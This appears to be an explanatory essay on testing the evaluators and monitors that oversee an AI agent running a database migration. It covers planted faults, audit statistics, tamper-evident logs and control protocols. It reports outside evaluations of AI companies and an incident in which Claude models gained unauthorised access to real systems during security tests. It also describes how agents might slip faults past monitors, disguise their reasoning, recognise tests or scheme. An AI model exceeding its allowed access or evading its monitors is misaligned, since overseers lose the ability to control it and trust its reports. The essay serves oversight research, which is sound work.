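Old tasks are a good test only for similar new ones. Most of the company's past migrations were probably smaller than this one, and a fuzzy task may never produce a result that experts accept. Testers can sometimes use a neighbouring field instead. For example, if nobody can judge advice about a new branch of mathematics, testers can ask for advice about an established branch, give the evaluator only as much information as it would have in the new branch, and have specialists grade its verdicts.

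Testing an evaluator with planted faults requires no waiting, because the tester already knows where the faults are. For example, an engineer could take a copy of the migration, add a conversion script that ignores time zones, and see whether the evaluator flags it. METR built SHUSHCAST, a prototype test that uses this principle to measure how well monitors catch agents that carry out a side task along with their main one.

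In a tougher version of the test, the company trains a copy of the agent to get a fault past the evaluator. It could put one marked, worthless record in the old database and reward the copy for deleting it while keeping a high score. Deleting this record is harmless, but doing so unnoticed takes nearly the same steps as deleting real customer records unnoticed. If the copy fails after a serious effort to train it, the real agent would probably fail too. If it succeeds, the company has found a weakness before it caused harm. How much a failure shows depends on how well the copy was trained, and the test covers only the kinds of fault people have thought to plant.

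When nobody knows the right answer, the company can train two copies of the agent to contradict each other, each giving advice that the evaluator rates highly. If both succeed, the evaluator has approved at least one piece of bad advice. If either fails, the evaluator could still be consistently wrong in one direction.

Delayed comparison is the most direct test of accuracy over a long horizon. The company saves each score on the night of the migration and checks it against the bills once they have gone out. If 100 migrations scored 0.9 and only 70 produced correct bills, the evaluator is overconfident, since chance would normally move the result by only about three percentage points. The company won't get the same evidence about low scores, because it normally cancels a migration that scores 0.2 and never learns whether it would have worked. The company may also be using a newer agent by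 the time the bills go out.

### What 300 clean audits establish

In a random audit, an expert re-examines scores that the company picks by chance after the evaluator has given them. Suppose the expert checks 300 and finds no error. If the evaluator's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* audits without an error give a limit of 3/*n*. One error in the 300 audits would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

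This limit applies only to the distribution of work that the sample came from, so it does not carry over from small migrations to a large one, or from an agent before training to the same agent afterwards. It is also valid only if the expert notices every error. If the expert notices only half of them, the limit is 2%.

An evaluator can also have a low error rate without catching any harmful steps. If one step in 1,000 is harmful, an evaluator that approves everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time and has a 74% chance of making no errors in 300 audits. To learn how often the evaluator misses harmful steps, the company has to test it on harmful steps. If it catches 300 out of 300 planted faults, its miss rate for faults of that kind is probably below 1%.

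Random audits are weak protection against deliberate deception, since checking 300 of the migration's 5,760 scores at random has a 95% chance of missing a lie if there is only one.

An error rate of 1% may also be far too high for a long job. If the evaluator has a 1% chance of error at each step and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes 200 judgements without an error is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

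or 13%. Over 5,760 steps it would make about 58 errors, and the chance of none is practically zero. For a 90% chance of scoring the whole migration without an error, its error rate would have to be about 1 in 55,000. Showing this with random audits would take about 164,000 of them without a single error, 28 times the number of steps in the migration.

This result depends heavily on the errors being independent. An evaluator that misjudges every step of one job in 100 and no steps of the others also has an error rate of 1%, but it makes no errors on 99% of jobs. The company can tell the two patterns apart by auditing a few whole jobs as well as scattered steps. Many wrong scores do no harm, but even 5,760 correct scores for separate steps would not have saved the 3,000 records.

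### The unit and the record

How much work the evaluator should score at once depends on how much time or computing power it can spend. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* calls for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, and a company can run the same experiment on a model. It could plant 50 faults in a migration and have the evaluator search for them one command at a time, one hour at a time and one day at a time, with the same total budget. The evaluator would probably do worst at the extremes, since single commands lack context and a full day contains too much to follow. The size that works best for the planted faults may not work for others, and an agent that spreads a fault over three days could still get past an evaluator that judges single days very well.

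A trusted evaluator's judgement is no use if the agent controls the evidence. The simplest protection is to have separate software write the log where the agent cannot change it. To test whether the evaluator detects tampering, an engineer can delete 20 entries from a copy of the log, or replace an error message with a reassuring one, and see whether the evaluator reports a gap or a contradiction. This test is little help with events that nobody thought to record, such as a phone call the agent placed through an outside service.

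The agent's written reasoning is useful but less secure evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, found that monitors that read an agent's reasoning catch more misbehaviour in practical settings than monitors that see only its actions. It warns that this advantage may not last as developers change their training methods and data or build larger models. Its tests could detect simple models that researchers had trained to disguise their reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments in which models gave a logical argument for an answer they had really taken from a hint. An evaluator can reasonably treat the agent's reasoning as grounds for suspicion, but should give it less weight when deciding whether to approve an action.

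### Shared mistakes, before and after training

To find out whether an evaluator shares its agent's blind spots, a company can collect mistakes the agent has made and mix them with similar mistakes by people. If the evaluator accepts 5% of the people's mistakes and 20% of the agent's, its errors overlap considerably with the agent's, and an accuracy figure based on human-written work would overstate how well it catches the agent's mistakes. The test leaves out the most worrying cases, because a mistake that the agent, the evaluator and the company's engineers all overlook is never collected. *AI Safety* recommends adding "heterogeneous and partially independent controls" to a model's assessment. A company can probably expect only partial independence, since even a simple program that counts customers depends on an engineer's idea of what to count.

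Training an agent against an evaluator can make the evaluator less reliable, as the Singapore Consensus also warns, so the company has to repeat its tests on the agent's newest work. If it retrains the agent every week, 300 audits at two minutes each take ten hours a week, and careful audits take longer. Between these tests, a check that isn't part of the reward can reveal a decline in the evaluator's reliability, but it can't reveal a fault in a rubric that both the check and the evaluator use.

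### Coverage and timing

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a gap in the company's search for incidents involving its own models. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems four times during security tests. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic first used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts, which turned up three of the incidents, but the search had left out a whole set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing set in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident.

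Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A better evaluator would not have found the fourth incident in July, because nobody had given it the transcript.

A company can check coverage by comparing the evaluator's records with a list from another source, such as a bill that lists every call to the agent's model. Any call on the bill that is missing from the evaluator's records is a gap in coverage. This comparison would miss work that isn't on the bill, such as the work of an agent that had copied itself to somebody else's computer.

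An evaluator's speed can matter more than its accuracy. UK AISI ran simulations in which one team wrote strategies for sabotaging code and another designed monitors to stop agents from using them. A weak first-round monitor that had to approve each action before it ran kept the system safer than the best third-round monitor, which reviewed actions afterwards. To test timing, the company can plant a destructive command and check whether the evaluator responds before the command does damage. An evaluator that passes this test when few agents are working may still fall behind when 1,000 are.

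### Cases that wait for a person

No evaluator is accurate enough to decide alone whether to allow an irreversible action. *AI Safety* describes a system in which ordinary software compares a model's predictions with fixed safety thresholds before allowing a consequential action, such as installing a software patch. The company could add a rule requiring a person to approve certain commands, including every deletion in the old database, whatever the evaluator predicts.

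To test the rule that certain commands must wait for a person's approval, an engineer can set up a migration in which deleting a table looks sensible and urgent, then see whether the command waits. This drill gives little evidence of whether people will read the request carefully after approving 50 others. The company should also check whether the evaluator's probabilities are accurate. Of the actions it rates as 60% likely to be safe, about 60% should turn out to be safe. An evaluator that is confident but wrong will not send actions to a person for review, so the list of commands that always wait should not depend on its judgement.

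### When the evaluator is itself an AI

The evaluator's honesty is the hardest condition to test. The Singapore Consensus describes the alignment of overseeing AIs as "itself unverified" and calls this a core gap in scalable oversight research. It adds that the gap matters more as developers use AI for their own research, including for safety oversight. A second model could check the first, but the developer would then need a reason to trust the second, so trust must eventually rest on something other than a model's judgment.

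A company can get some evidence of whether an evaluator is reliable by testing it on work with planted faults or known outcomes. If the evaluator gives a high score to work containing a fault that it has correctly identified in other tests, the company should investigate why. But the Singapore Consensus notes that models can now often tell when they are being tested. Mixing test cases into ordinary work makes them harder to recognise, but the company can't be sure that the evaluator hasn't recognised them.

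Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives several grounds for trusting the company's models. It argues that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment that is both hidden and present in all situations is "very unlikely". It supports the second claim with four arguments, each with a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to go wrong, and a review of how the company trained its current models, each make it "somewhat unlikely".

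Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, the assessment of current models and the experience with earlier ones would both be weaker evidence, for the same reason.

Bengio and colleagues instead try to make the evaluator trustworthy by design, as a predictor with no goals of its own. The Singapore Consensus describes how such a predictor could reject any action that might violate a plausible reading of the safety rules, perhaps with a numerical limit on the chance of missing an unsafe one. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), acknowledges that people could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out its answer and telling it what happened. A company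 that relied on the predictor's design would therefore also have to check the software around it. If the migration agent could keep asking the predictor which script would pass, the predictor would be helping to write the plan it was supposed to judge.

This evaluator is not yet available for testing. Bengio founded the Montreal organisation LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the work as still under way.

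In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt discusses letting AIs take over nearly all the work of making later AIs safe, which requires much more trust than relying on an evaluator. For this to go well, the AIs must not be scheming and must do good work on confusing problems where nobody can check the results. A model could meet either requirement without the other. Greenblatt concentrates on the second and assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming and anything else that would make behavioural tests misleading. A company could not use the same tests to establish that its evaluator is honest, because they are valid only if the evaluator is honest.

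Two of Greenblatt's suggestions would also help with an ordinary evaluator. One is to rely on models only slightly more capable than the work requires, since less capable models are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. The other is to hand over decisions one kind at a time. For example, the company could let the evaluator decide when the agent may rebuild an index, while people still decide on deletions. For tasks where the company does not trust the model, it can use what Greenblatt calls control, arranging the work so that even a scheming model could not do serious damage. Greenblatt expects control to stop working once models are capable enough, so for the most advanced systems it only delays the decision about whether to trust them.

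### Checks from outside the company

A company that tests its own evaluator has a financial interest in good results. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators about the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these outside evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings do not influence decisions.

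Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests cannot show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents or how the company responds to an alarm. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments of how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do and how well aligned its models are, with detailed reports at least every three months.

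*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, Apollo, November 2026) lists six claims for testing the monitors that watch agents inside AI companies. The first is that monitors cover every place where the company uses agents internally. The second is that they would detect a rogue deployment, meaning an agent working within the company but outside its developers' control. The third is that the monitors can be trusted. These three claims correspond closely to the conditions of coverage, accuracy and honesty. The third will probably be the hardest to support, because developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

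The proposal covers whether anyone would notice an agent undermining a monitor and disclose the incident properly. It deliberately excludes measures that contain or block an agent. A company could therefore satisfy claims about detection even if it lost its customer database, provided it discovered the loss afterwards.

Apollo Research has begun testing its approach at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months there, with agreed limits on their access. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

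According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to say confidently that its models never attempted such subversion during internal use. That claim will be very hard to verify, and random audits can't establish it. If a company has a million transcripts and finds no attempts in a random 300, almost 10,000 of the million could still contain them. A monitor that reads every transcript could support a stronger claim, but only if outsiders had tested the monitor first.

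METR has carried out several outside assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of misalignment risks from agents inside AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that in July the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

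A conclusion that depends on limited capability has to be checked again with every stronger model. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review used only the company's internal report, so they could judge its argument but not run their own tests. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

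METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

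More access does not by itself produce good tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies rarely make standard claims that outsiders could clearly prove or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on it. Outsiders can check coverage by counting transcripts and measure detection with planted faults, but they have much less evidence for judging a monitor's honesty.

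### Applying the conditions to the migration

The company with the new database chooses a small frozen model as its evaluator. The model fails quizzes about how an AI could deceive its overseers, so the company has a reasonable case that it is honest. The company then mixes 300 planted faults into the evaluator's ordinary work, 150 lost customer records and 150 wrong time zones. If the evaluator catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of faults of these two kinds, but the test doesn't measure how often it misses other kinds.

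Accuracy over three weeks is harder to establish. Suppose the company has 30 old migrations with known bills, and the evaluator judged all 30 correctly. Its error rate could still be almost 10%, and it could be higher for this migration if the old ones were smaller. So the company should not accept the new database based only on the evaluator's forecast.

The evaluator scores every command before it runs and reviews the work every hour. Hourly reviews would not connect the temporary table in the 9th hour with the deletion script in the 25th, so the evaluator also keeps a list of records that the agent has set aside, and does not pass the job until the list is empty. The database software sends its own record of every change to a computer that the agent cannot use. After the job, an ordinary program checks the new database for each customer in a backup and simulates next month's bills. The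 models' misunderstandings can't affect this program, but the engineer who wrote it may also have forgotten to account for time zones.

The company does not train the agent on the scores. The agent's supplier may still update it, so the company repeats its tests after each update. Every command goes through the evaluator, including those from helper agents. At one second per command, this adds 96 minutes to a two-day job.

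If 1% of commands wait for an engineer's approval, the engineer gets about 58 requests, or one every 50 minutes. This is manageable, but the engineer could still develop approval fatigue. The company could require approval only for deletions and for commands that the evaluator is unsure about, and divide the requests between two engineers.

These arrangements satisfy the conditions on evidence, coverage and human approval fairly well, but the company has only partial evidence of the evaluator's honesty and its accuracy over three weeks. It can make up for much of this by keeping the old database in read-only form for three weeks, until the bills have gone out. If the evaluator and the final checks both miss the loss of the 3,000 customers' records, the old database will still contain them when the missing bills reveal the mistake.
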